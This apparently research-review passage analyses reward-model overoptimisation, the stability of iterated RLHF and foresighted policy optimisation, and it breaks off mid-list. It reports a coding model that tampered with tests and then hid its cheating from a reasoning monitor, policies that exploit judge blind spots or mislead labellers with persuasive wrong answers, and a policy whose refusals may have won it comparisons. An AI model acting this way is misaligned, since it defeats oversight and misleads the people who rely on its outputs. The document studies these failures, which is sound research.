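How well benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's performance also depends on the type of optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy on its test is a good guide to how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that, across several language models, a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement of the policy trained with it, as measured by another reward model. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted improvement better. Liu and colleagues' two reasoning judges fit this pattern, since they had almost equal agreement scores but opposite results in training.

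These studies probably disagree partly because they measured accuracy on different outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. The reward model started out accurate on the policy's outputs, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples typical of the current policy restored its accuracy on that policy's outputs, and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum.

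Studies that harden a reward model on purpose mostly report little or no loss of accuracy:

- Bukharin and colleagues found that training could run three times as long before overoptimisation appeared, and that it produced better policies. After two rounds of adding attacks to the training data, their attack method no longer succeeded.
- Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, penalised reward models for giving an altered answer a higher score than the original. They report that combining several kinds of alteration improved both ordinary performance and robustness, and reduced overoptimisation in RLHF. Training on one kind of attack often gave little protection against others.
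- *ARES* (2026) repaired a reward model's safety weaknesses and then tested it on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark. Accuracy on one difficult set of safety prompts rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, while accuracy on chat and reasoning changed by less than half a percentage point.

These results fit the finding that robust training can help when data are scarce. They are weaker evidence that robustness doesn't reduce accuracy, because an average over standard test answers can hide lower accuracy on good but unusual ones. The threshold example predicts a loss of accuracy only where some outputs are easier to game than others and the judge can't tell which. None of these comparisons varied how much easier some outputs were to game while holding the rest of the judge fixed, so we still don't know how much accuracy real reward models would lose.

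## How strongly a trained policy reacts to a change in the judge

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely run the RLHF pipeline just once, and developers keep updating the reward models that judge the outputs. By the retraining theorem, this loop converges if a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Perdomo and colleagues assume this property of the distribution map. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, we can work out in an ideal case whether it holds, which depends mostly on β.

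### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability of output y under the reference model, and let s(y) be the judge's score for it. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

(average of s(y) over outputs from π) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The solution is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the score, which gives s(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only if π equals π\*, so no other policy does as well.

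If one output scores d more than another, training therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(d/β), compared with the reference model. In the earlier example, the model's unusual answers scored one point less than its conventional ones and β was 0.2, so training divided the odds of an unusual answer by e⁵, or about 148.

The policy depends on the scores only through their ratio to β. Multiplying every score and β by ten gives the same policy, so a value of β means little unless you know how widely the scores vary. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the policy unchanged.

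### A bound on the reaction

Now take two judges whose scores differ by at most δ on every output. The distance between their ideal policies has a simple bound:

1. The second policy is the first one reweighted by exp(g(y)), where g is the difference in scores divided by β. It lies between −δ/β and δ/β.
2. The KL divergence between the policies is the logarithm of the average of exp(g − ḡ), where ḡ is the average of g and both averages run over outputs of the first policy.
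3. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, says that this logarithm is at most R²/8 if g stays within an interval of length R. Here R is 2δ/β, so the divergence is at most δ²/(2β²).
4. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, which gives δ/(2β).

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of outputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. If we measure a change in the policy by this distance and a change in the judge by the largest change in any score, the ideal policy has a finite sensitivity, L = 1/(2β).

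*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a closely related result for training with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many options. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. Xu treats each token as a separate action and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. The bound is δ/(2α(1 − γ)), where α is the weight on the bonus and δ is the largest change in the reward for any token. It is 100 times looser with γ = 0.99 than with γ = 0, because small changes in the reward for each token add up over a long answer. If a judge scores only finished outputs, the whole output is a single action and γ = 0, so the bound is the same as the one above.

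Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability. One judge scores them 0.1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 0.1, so δ is 0.1.

| β | Probability of the answer with the higher score | Distance between the two policies | Bound δ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.9999 | 5 |

Swapping the scores hardly changes the policy at β = 1, but at β = 0.01 the two policies almost never give the same answer. The bound is uninformative at β = 0.01 because it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance. The exact distance is tanh(δ/(2β)), which is provably the largest for any pair of judges with the same δ.

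The second column shows the drawback of a weak reaction. A policy trained at β = 1 barely changes in response to a judge error of 0.1, but it also barely learns from a true difference of 0.1. The penalty weakens both responses equally, so a developer who raises β to make the loop more stable also gives up some of the intended improvement from training.

The retraining theorem measures the reaction in Wasserstein distance per unit of change in the judge's parameters, but the bound carries over. If no two outputs are more than B apart, and a unit change in the parameters changes no score by more than K, then the reaction ε is at most BK/(2β). The theorem's condition, ε < m/S, therefore holds whenever the penalty β exceeds BKS/(2m). The theorem also requires the judge's loss to be smooth and strongly convex.

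### Ties and jumps

As β goes to zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output and becomes an exact best responder. A small change in the judge then usually has no effect on the policy. If the best output leads by 0.3, for example, it stays the best as long as every score changes by less than 0.15. But if two outputs tie for the highest score, an arbitrarily small change can move all the probability to one of them.

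Xu proves that the map from rewards to optimal policies is discontinuous where outputs tie for the highest reward. If m outputs tie and the policy chooses among them evenly, raising one of their scores by any amount moves the policy by a total variation distance of (m − 1)/m, or 0.9 for ten outputs. Ties and near-ties are common in language because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

Many of these jumps are harmless, however. Total variation distance treats a paraphrase as a completely different output, so a policy that switches from one good wording to another moves a long way by this measure without getting worse. A tie is dangerous when one answer is good and the other exploits a flaw in the judge.

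Developers can also use ties deliberately, since a small penalty is enough to choose among many equally correct answers. Xu describes a method that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token its reasoning runs over or under the requested length. Being off by 100 tokens loses only 0.03, but the trained models still learned to control their length.

Xu also interprets some known training failures as jumps. In one experiment, a model rewarded for passing tests on coding tasks had learned to tamper with the tests. When researchers added a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the model cheated less often, but the cheating that remained almost never showed up in its written reasoning. This is weak evidence of a discontinuity, because nobody knows how large the change in reward was, as Xu acknowledges. A smooth map can also produce a large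 change in the policy if the judge changes a lot.

### Rare outputs and strict verdicts

The bound requires that the judges differ by at most δ on every output, including outputs that the reference model almost never writes, so a small average difference is not enough. Suppose two judges agree on everything except one kind of output, which the reference model produces once in every 10,000 outputs and the second judge scores one point higher. The judges' average difference on the reference model's outputs is 0.0001. After training against the second judge, this kind of output makes up 0.03% of the policy's outputs at β = 1, 1.5% at β = 0.2 and 69% at β = 0.1.

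A fixed test set would probably not reveal this difference. A developer could find it by comparing the judges on outputs from policies trained against each one, but only after training those policies.

When a judge only accepts or rejects, even a slight move of its threshold changes some scores from 0 to 1, so δ is 1, its worst-case value. But the judge gives every accepted output the same score, so as β goes to zero, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to accepted outputs instead of concentrating on one of them.

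The reaction then depends on how much the judge accepted before. If it accepted 30% of the reference model's outputs for a prompt and now accepts another 1% of them, the policy moves by 0.01/0.31, or about 0.03. If it accepted only 0.1% before, the same change moves the policy by about 0.91. With an accept-or-reject judge, the loop can therefore be stable on easy prompts but unstable on prompts where the judge accepts almost nothing.

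### Exact and noisy responders

Exact responses cause the same problem in strategic classification. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) examines the field's usual assumption that every agent knows the classifier and responds perfectly. Under this assumption, agents either move to the boundary or stay where they are, so many cluster at the boundary and none remain just below it.

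Real populations seldom look like this. Many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff, but the distribution of scores shows no visible jump there. In a field experiment in Kenya, participants earned money if an app guessed that they had a high income. Their responses varied widely even when they could see the app's formula. Scores on New York's school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, but teachers had caused them by raising scores slightly during grading so that students passed. The jumps vanished after the state reformed its grading.

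The exact-response assumption also makes stability fragile. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no threshold on a single feature is stable if any fraction of the agents, however small, never moves while the rest respond exactly. In the uniform example, where agents at 0.5 or above deserve to pass, a threshold of 0.6 is stable if everyone can move up by 0.2, because nobody is left just below 0.6.

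Now suppose 10% of agents do not move. Some of them are between 0.5 and 0.6 and deserve to pass, so lowering the threshold to 0.5 corrects their verdicts and adds no errors on the current data. Undeserving agents then gather at 0.5, and the next retraining puts the threshold just above them. If thresholds come in steps of 0.01, retraining raises the threshold one step at a time from 0.50 to 0.59, then drops it back to 0.50, and the cycle repeats.

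Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each agent responds exactly, but to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Some agents stop short of the real boundary and fill the empty stretch just below it, so lowering the threshold visibly increases the classification error. In this model, a locally stable classifier, meaning one where the slope of the classification error is zero on the data it brings about, exists even if some agents never move. In their simulations, the classifier also swings much less during retraining. Letting agents differ in how hard it is for them to move, or settle for a nearly optimal move, does not help, because agents who move still never stop short of the boundary.

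Their bound on the reaction is that two classifiers whose parameters are a distance d apart produce populations at most d/(2σ) apart in total variation. This has the same form as δ/(2β), with d in place of δ and σ in place of β, and the reason is similar. Two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and centres d apart have a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²), and applying Pinsker's inequality gives the bound.

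A randomised response therefore has the same stabilising effect whether it comes from agents' mistakes or from a penalty in training. But a developer can choose β, whereas an owner can only estimate σ, because it describes the population. A developer who picks a very small β and trains for long enough will face a policy something like the teachers in New York, who knew the rule and controlled the outcome.

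Exact responses don't always cause jumps. In *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020) give the example of agents who value each extra point of score equally and whose penalty for moving a distance d is d²/(2c). The population then shifts by at most c per unit of change in the classifier. The policy in the earlier example of a judge with one weight was of this kind, so it changed smoothly with the weight even though it responded exactly.

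The KL penalty has the same effect on the policy as the quadratic cost has on these agents. The average score is linear in the policy's probabilities, so without a penalty the best choice is always at an extreme. With the penalty, each further shift in probability is penalized more than the last, so the best choice moves gradually as the judge changes.

### When a weak penalty keeps retraining from settling

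As an example of a retraining loop, suppose answers to a prompt are short, medium or long, with lengths 0, 1 and 2. Medium answers have quality 1 and the others 0. The reference model writes 50% short, 40% medium and 10% long answers. The judge predicts quality from length with a straight line, so it can favour longer answers or shorter ones but can't score medium answers above both. In each round, the developer fits the line to the current outputs and trains a new policy from the reference model.

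The first fit has a slope of 0.36, because long answers are rare and medium ones are better than short ones. At β = 1, the policy shifts moderately towards longer answers. The next three fits have slopes of 0.21, 0.28 and 0.24, and the slopes converge to 0.25. At that point 44% of answers are medium, a modest improvement on the reference model.

At β = 0.1, the same first slope produces a policy that writes long answers 90% of the time. In those outputs, length correlates with low quality, so the next slope is −0.88 and the policy writes almost only short answers. The slope then becomes about 1, and almost every answer is long. The loop keeps alternating between short and long answers forever, and hardly any answer is good. When β is below about 0.46, even small deviations from the stable slope grow.

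A stable slope of 0.07 still exists at β = 0.1, and it would make 47% of the answers medium, more than at β = 1. Plain retraining doesn't reach this slope, but retraining with the old outputs kept in the training set does. If every round has equal weight, the slopes go from 0.36 to −0.09, 0.02 and 0.05, and then approach 0.07. This method, called follow-the-leader, also stabilised the one-weight judge.

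A more flexible judge that could score each length separately would not have this problem. Any data with all three lengths would give it the right scores, and retraining would finish after one round.

### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this kind of loop with language models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the judges had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 instructions and the large model picked the better of two answers to each. The researchers then trained a new judge on these preferences and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

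They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and set the penalty β to 0.0001. At the ideal optimum, a difference of 0.001 between two scores would then multiply the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The bound δ/(2β) is informative only for judges whose scores differ by less than 0.0002 on every output.

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues describe their setup as a case of performative prediction. They argue that the retraining theorem doesn't apply, because small changes in the reward model can lead to large changes in the policy that PPO finds, so the distribution map is generally not ε-sensitive. They did not measure this. The ideal policy does have a finite sensitivity for any β above zero, but at β = 0.0001 it is L = 5,000, far too large for a useful guarantee.

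The actual policies may have reacted less strongly than this. A policy trained for 6,000 small steps stops well short of the ideal optimum, and policies that start from the same point and take a limited number of similar steps should end up fairly close together. The length of the run may therefore limit the reaction more than the penalty does. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. To settle the question, someone would have to train policies from the same starting point against slightly different judges and compare their outputs.

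Over the four rounds, the gap between the judge's score and the large model's score narrowed, and the large model's scores rose. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained under every method. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of the two models' scores and found a problem that the averages did not show, which was that the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

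They compared several ways of running the loop:

- **Preference data.** Training each judge on the data from all rounds so far worked best. After one round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from the start collapsed to negative scores from the large model. After four rounds, policies stayed positive at that distance whichever way the researchers combined the data.
- **Judges.** Averaging the judges from all rounds, either their scores or their weights, was no clear improvement on using the latest one. With the larger judges, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of pooling the data.
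- **Starting point.** Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies carried over from the previous round recovered poorly once they had overoptimised, and their average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy gave steady gains but did not rescue the worst runs.

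Pooling seems to have helped mostly by giving the judge more labels, and only a little by damping the swings between rounds, so its success is weak support for follow the leader. By the fourth round, the pooled judge had been trained on four times as much data as a judge trained on the latest round alone. When Wolf and colleagues mixed data from all rounds but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than using the latest round.

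The poor recovery of carried-over policies matters for the theory because these policies depend on earlier judges as well as the current one. Restarting from the original model removes this dependence, so it also brings the experiment closest to the basic framework.

The runs improved steadily, with no sign of the alternation in the length example. But there were only four rounds, and restarting the policy and pooling the data both work against such swings. Wolf and colleagues also describe a stable judge as one that is not overoptimised. That is too optimistic, because a stable judge can still be a poor fit for the outputs that training against it produces.

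Because the models are small, one seed of one configuration took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, plus 18 for scoring, so repeating it eight times was feasible. The repetition makes the comparisons between methods more trustworthy. The experiments can't show how the loop behaves once the policy can mislead the labeller as well as the judge. Liu and colleagues saw an 8-billion-parameter policy mislead their gold judge, but a policy with 410 million parameters is much less likely to do so. Human labellers are also less consistent than a single reward model.

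### Larger policies

Two studies from 2026 used larger policies and were less encouraging. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*) found that standard iterated training can get worse over repeated rounds, because the policy exploits a blind spot in the judge and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces the error. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, they report that penalising the policy for its influence on the next judge produced better-aligned responses than standard iterated training.

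The same analysis also covers the reverse effect, how far the judge moves when the outputs change. If one output becomes slightly more common, the refitted judge moves in proportion to the slope of its loss on that output, divided by the curvature of its total loss. A judge with a flat loss therefore moves a long way in response to a few new examples. The retraining theorem expresses this with the ratio S/m, so a loop can be unstable even if the policy reacts moderately.

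The judge's flexibility may partly explain why Wolf and colleagues saw improvement while Gauthier and colleagues saw collapse. In tests with small neural networks, Gauthier and colleagues found collapse particularly likely when the judge was too simple to represent true quality, as the straight line is in the length example.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy so that, on prompts with a certain phrase, its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Given pairs of similar answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred the one with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs, because the better answers in its training data tended to contain the word.

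The reward model's scores averaged 5.84 for answers with the word and 5.23 for answers without it. By the formula for the ideal policy, a bonus of 0.61 for the word alone would raise its frequency from 19% to 31% at β = 1, and to 99% at β = 0.1. In the experiment, PPO raised it to nearly 100%, partly because the answers with the word were also better.

Hahm and colleagues report that iterated RLHF, which retrains the judge on new outputs, did not fully remove the bias without lowering the quality of the responses. The judge can learn from new preference labels to separate the word from quality only if the policy still writes good answers without it. A policy that reacts strongly to the first judge soon stops writing such answers, so the next round of labels contains little evidence for correcting the judge.

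## Who moves first, the judge or the policy

Strategic classification treats the judge as the leader, but in iterated RLHF the policy could equally be the leader, since its outputs determine the next judge. The order matters because the leader can plan for the other side's response, which can change the outcome for both.

### The slower side leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that who moves first depends on how often each side updates. One of their examples is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it, so the filter leads. If the platform instead retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter they see when they write an email will soon be replaced. Most of their clicks then depend on the filter trained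 on the new emails, so the spammers lead, and they do best by writing emails that produce a lenient filter.

Similarly, drivers on ride-sharing platforms have occasionally logged off together so that the pricing algorithm registers a shortage and raises fares, then logged back on.

In the formal model, the slower side updates once per period and the faster side updates τ times. If τ is large, the faster side gets close to its best response before the slower side moves again, so the slower side effectively chooses first. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the slower side's average regret also approaches zero, its results approach those of the equilibrium in which it leads. An owner who can update at any speed can therefore choose whether to lead or follow.

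Leading is harder than following, which only requires the owner to fit the current data. An owner who leads has to vary the classifier at random to learn how agents respond, as in the model of Dong and colleagues. The regret bound again grows in proportion to T^(3/4) over T periods.

### When both sides do better if the agents lead

In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, because the follower sees the leader's move before choosing. In other games, either role can be better. Zrnic and colleagues show that in a simple linear regression, both sides can prefer the agents to lead.

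In a version with one feature, quality q has average 0 and variance 1, and the agents raise their feature to x = q + m, where m is the same for everyone and at most 2. The judge predicts q as w·x. Its average squared error is (1 − w)² + w²m², and the agents' average gain in score is w·m.

If the judge moves first, any positive weight makes the agents inflate by the full 2, so the judge's best weight is 0.2. If the agents move first, they know the judge will respond to inflation m with the weight 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is then m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1, because more inflation would make the judge rely less on the feature.

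| | Inflation m | Judge's weight | Judge's error | Agents' gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Agents lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This example is less convincing than it looks, because a judge with a constant term would subtract the inflation and make no error, whether it moved before or after the policy.

Frankel and Kartik's one-weight judge is a better test because it has a constant term and some outputs are easier to inflate than others. With s² = 1, its error is 0.289 if the judge leads and 0.318 if the developer keeps retraining. If the policy leads, refitting the judge makes its average prediction equal to the average quality, so inflation gains the policy nothing on average and still incurs the penalty for gaming. The policy therefore does best by not inflating, and the judge can use a weight of 1 without error.

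The policy can move first only if it acts as a single agent. One loan applicant among thousands has almost no effect on the next classifier, so they still gain by gaming the current one. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the whole population as choosing one joint action, which is a strong assumption for loan applicants but more natural for a language model.

Zrnic and colleagues also prove that in logistic regression neither side does worse when the agents lead, if only undeserving agents change their features and there is a limit on how far they can change them. In simulations with a limit of 2, both sides did strictly better with the agents leading when 10% or 50% of agents deserved to pass. Who led made no difference in the long run when 90% deserved to pass, or when the limit was 1. The results are all for linear and logistic models with agents who want the highest score,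 and Zrnic and colleagues leave open how far the results generalise. They also note that if both sides want to lead, each may try to update more slowly than the other, and the two sides may end up not interacting at all.

### Frozen judges and refreshed judges

A judge that stays frozen for thousands of policy updates, as in the 6,000-step rounds of Wolf and colleagues, changes more slowly than the policy, so its developer can lead. But a leader has to choose the judge according to how the policy will respond, while iterated RLHF fits the judge to outputs that already exist. In the one-weight example, this leads to the stable weight of 0.682 instead of the optimal 0.590.

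If the developer instead refits the judge after every small policy update, the policy is the slower side. It still doesn't effectively lead, because ordinary reinforcement learning raises its score under the current judge without accounting for how each update affects the next judge. The theorem of Zrnic and colleagues requires the slower side to learn from what happens after the faster side reacts, so it doesn't apply to this kind of training. In the one-weight example, the weight again settles at 0.682.

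So changing the update frequency alone would probably not produce the better outcome in which the policy leads. The training method would also have to account for the next judge.

### A gradient that includes the next judge

Gauthier and colleagues work out what such a method would look like. They make the policy the leader and the retrained judge the follower. Let p be the policy's parameters, φ the judge's parameters, and J(p, φ) the average score minus the KL penalty. If φ\*(p) is the judge that best fits the outputs of policy p, the full gradient of the policy's objective is

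∂J/∂p + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ\*/dp).

The term ∂J/∂p is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the judge fixed. The rest is the steering term, which is the effect of the policy on the next judge multiplied by the effect of that judge on the policy's average score.

Following the full gradient is equivalent to ordinary training with a different reward for each output y:

effective reward of y = score of y + g · I(y).

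Here I(y) measures how the judge's fitted parameters change if y becomes slightly more common, and g measures how the policy's average score changes with those parameters. An output gets a bonus if producing more of it leads to a judge that gives the policy higher scores.

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for retraining that reinforces the errors the policy exploits, and they attribute it to the missing steering term. Without that term, the loop can fail to reach the equilibrium in which the policy leads.

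If the labels are right, retraining the judge on an output it overrates should lower that output's score, so it is not obvious why retraining would reinforce the error. One proposed explanation is that by the time the judge has corrected its error, the policy has shifted to other outputs that the judge overrates.

A linear example shows how retraining can fail to correct a judge. Outputs are vectors, the judge scores an output y as w·y, and the policy incurs a penalty of (β/2)‖y‖². The policy's best response is y = w/β, which points in the same direction as w. When the judge trains on this output, w changes length but not direction. If that direction was wrong at the start, the policy never produces an output that would correct it.

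The loop also overshoots the best point along this direction. In their experiment, the highest possible utility is 10. With a typical starting direction, their formulas imply that the best output in that direction has a utility of about 6, but the loop settles on an output with a utility of about 4.

### Does a foresighted policy correct itself?

Gauthier and colleagues claim that a policy that follows the full gradient is self-correcting, because it discounts outputs that the judge overrates. But they also note that an output gets a bonus if it pushes the judge towards overrating it. Their formula allows both effects, and which one occurs depends on how the developer fits the judge and whether the labels are right.

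Suppose the developer retrains the judge by fitting it with squared error to labels on the policy's current outputs, and the judge has an unpenalised constant term. At the best fit, the policy's average score equals the average label, whatever else the judge gets wrong, because otherwise changing the constant would reduce the error.

In this case, the steering term for each output equals its label minus its score. An output with a score of 8 and a label of 3 has a steering term of −5, so its effective reward is 3. A foresighted policy is therefore in effect trained on the labels. If people label outputs correctly, the policy gains nothing by misleading the judge.

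If people mislabel answers, the policy learns to exploit their mistakes. Suppose honest answers to a hard question get an average label of 0.8, because some are wrong and people notice. The policy can instead write a persuasive wrong answer, which gets a label of 1 if people miss the flaw and 0 if they catch it. Even a policy that looks ahead to the next judge will prefer the persuasive answer if people miss the flaw more than 80% of the time, because that judge will learn from the same mistaken labels.

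Correct labels are not always enough either. In the regression example without a constant term, every label is correct, but agents who move first still inflate by 1 and gain 0.5.

The same problem can arise when a judge is trained on comparisons between answers. In the pairwise version of Gauthier and colleagues' model, people compare the policy's answer with one from a fixed reference model. The judge learns only from differences in score, so any constant term cancels out. Suppose the judge scores a single feature, the policy inflates that feature by m, and the two models' answers are equally good on average. The fitted weight w is still positive, because better answers have higher values of the feature. The policy's answers therefore score w·m higher on average than the reference answers, even though every label is right. A judge that detected the inflation would reduce this gain.

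The labels also have to cover the policy's current outputs. If the developer pools them with labels from earlier rounds, the judge's average score matches the average label only over the whole pool. The policy could then gain from outputs that lead the judge to overrate new answers and underrate old ones. Pooling helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but they did not train their policies to look ahead.

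### Foresighted policy optimisation

The correction that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the training objective with an adjustable weight. Computing it exactly would require inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the judge's loss, which is far too large for a real reward model. They replace this matrix with the identity, replace the average slope g with the slope for the output itself, and use the current judge instead of the refitted one. With squared error, the relaxed correction is

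−(score − true value) × ‖slope of the score‖².

This always lowers the reward of an overrated output, so it can't produce the bonus for misleading the judge. But it is closer to a direct penalty on the judge's errors than to the incentive of a policy that moves first, and it requires knowing the true value of every output it is applied to.

A "lookahead" version avoids this requirement by using the change in an output's score from the previous judge to the current one. If retraining lowered the score, the output was probably overrated, and the correction lowers its reward further.

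They tested the relaxed version in two simulations where the true utility was known:

- **Linear judge.** Outputs had 50 dimensions, and only three of them affected utility. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary loop put more and more into the 47 useless dimensions and its utility fell. With the correction, the policy came close to the best output.
- **Small neural network.** Outputs had ten dimensions, and the judge had two hidden layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary loop at first improved and then drifted away from the best output, while the corrected policy came close to it. The result held across five random seeds.

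The small-network tests also suggest simpler remedies. With hidden layers of 256 units, the ordinary loop mostly avoided collapse. Training the judge on the latest 500 outputs instead of only the latest one did not reliably help, but training it on every past output brought the ordinary loop close to the optimum. A developer would want to try a larger judge and more data before adding a correction that needs true values.

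The language-model test started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ran for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In every round the policy wrote eight short answers, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A frozen copy of the original model, standing in for human labellers, compared the chosen answer with one of its own, and the researchers used the result to update the judge's final layer. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

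| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against the ordinary loop | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against the ordinary loop | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version had much more information than the ordinary loop. It used the stand-in's preferences on all eight candidates, while the ordinary loop used them only on the chosen answer. The comparison doesn't include the obvious alternative of picking the candidate that the stand-in rates highest.

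The stand-in is also a strange substitute for people, because it rated answers by how probable their text was under the original model. Favouring high-probability answers may have kept the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. Some of the relaxed policy's sample answers are refusals, including one to a question about vaccines and DNA that the ordinary policy answered correctly. The evaluator had instructions to penalise confident false claims, so refusing may have helped the relaxed policy win.

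The lookahead version is the fairer test because it had no extra labels when choosing answers. Its estimate of whether the judge was overrating an answer had the right sign about 93% of the time. But its advantage over the ordinary loop was small (p = 0.029 on a one-sided test) and comes from one training run per method. The experiment also doesn't show that the ordinary loop collapsed, because it compares the trained policies only with each other, not with the original model.

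The theory's main limitation is that it assumes the judge's loss is strongly convex. Under this assumption, exactly one judge fits best, and it changes smoothly as the outputs change. Without it, retraining on slightly different data could produce quite different judges, and the policy's influence on the next judge may have no definite value. Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption at 81 points in a small-network run, and it failed at every one.

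The relaxed correction also pointed in nearly the same direction as the one with the full matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This suggests that replacing the matrix does little harm, but even the full formula describes how the judge responds only if the assumption holds.

### Judges that lead and policies that plan ahead

Earlier work made the judge the leader. According to Gauthier and colleagues, *PARL* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) treats the policy as the follower and calculates the steering gradient for that order. This gradient measures how a change in the judge alters the policy that training produces. A developer who used it would choose the judge based on the results of training a policy against it.

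To lead in this way, a developer must learn how the policy responds, and a policy that plans ahead could respond misleadingly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for learners and agents in general. For example, a buyer who expects a seller to learn from each sale may refuse a fair price today to get a lower one later.

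Their solution is to make the learner slower to react. Suppose the agent values a payoff one round later at γ times its present value, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the learner ignores each response for D rounds. Anything the agent does now can affect only payoffs at least D rounds away, which are worth at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

in total. The agent will therefore never give up more than this amount in the current round to mislead the learner. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds brings the limit below 0.01. With γ = 0.99, it takes 917 rounds.

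The learner must also tolerate responses that are only approximately best, and it learns more slowly. For strategic classification, Haghtalab and colleagues give a regret bound that grows with T^(3/4), the same rate as for agents who don't plan ahead, but is larger by a factor of (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4). This factor is only about 3 at γ = 0.99.

How quickly the judge should react depends on what the agent gains by looking ahead. This explains why the advice here differs from the finding that both sides can gain when the judge reacts quickly and the policy leads. The buyer gets a lower price by misleading the seller, so the seller should react slowly. In the one-weight example, the policy can't raise its average score by misleading a judge that the developer refits to correct labels, so a quick reaction removes the incentive to game the judge. If the labels contain errors that the policy can exploit,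 its position is closer to the buyer's.

Ordinary RLHF updates use only the current judge's scores, so they don't directly reward the policy for misleading later judges. With a policy trained this way, delaying updates to the judge would bring little benefit and would leave the judge out of date for longer.

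## Error guarantees when the outputs react to the judge

A calibrated judge loses its guarantee when training changes the outputs, because its threshold fits only the outputs that people labelled. Two papers study guarantees that allow for this reaction. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to loosen a threshold gradually while keeping the error rate below a chosen target. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examines when a guarantee can hold at the stable point that repeated retraining leads to. Both papers use lending as their main example and simulate how borrowers respond, so applying their results to AI judges is an extrapolation.

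### Loosening the threshold in small steps

Suppose a judge accepts every output that scores at least λ, and that a threshold of 1 accepts nothing. The loss is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts and people would reject. A developer wants the lowest threshold that keeps this loss at or below α, since a lower threshold accepts more good outputs. The method of Li and colleagues then works as follows:

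1. Start at the safest threshold, where the loss is certain to be zero.
2. Deploy the current threshold, let the outputs react, and label a fresh sample of them.
3. Use this sample to calculate the loss that each lower threshold would have had.
4. Move to the lowest threshold at which the measured loss, plus a sampling margin, plus τ times the size of the step, is at most α.
5. Repeat until the steps become too small to matter.

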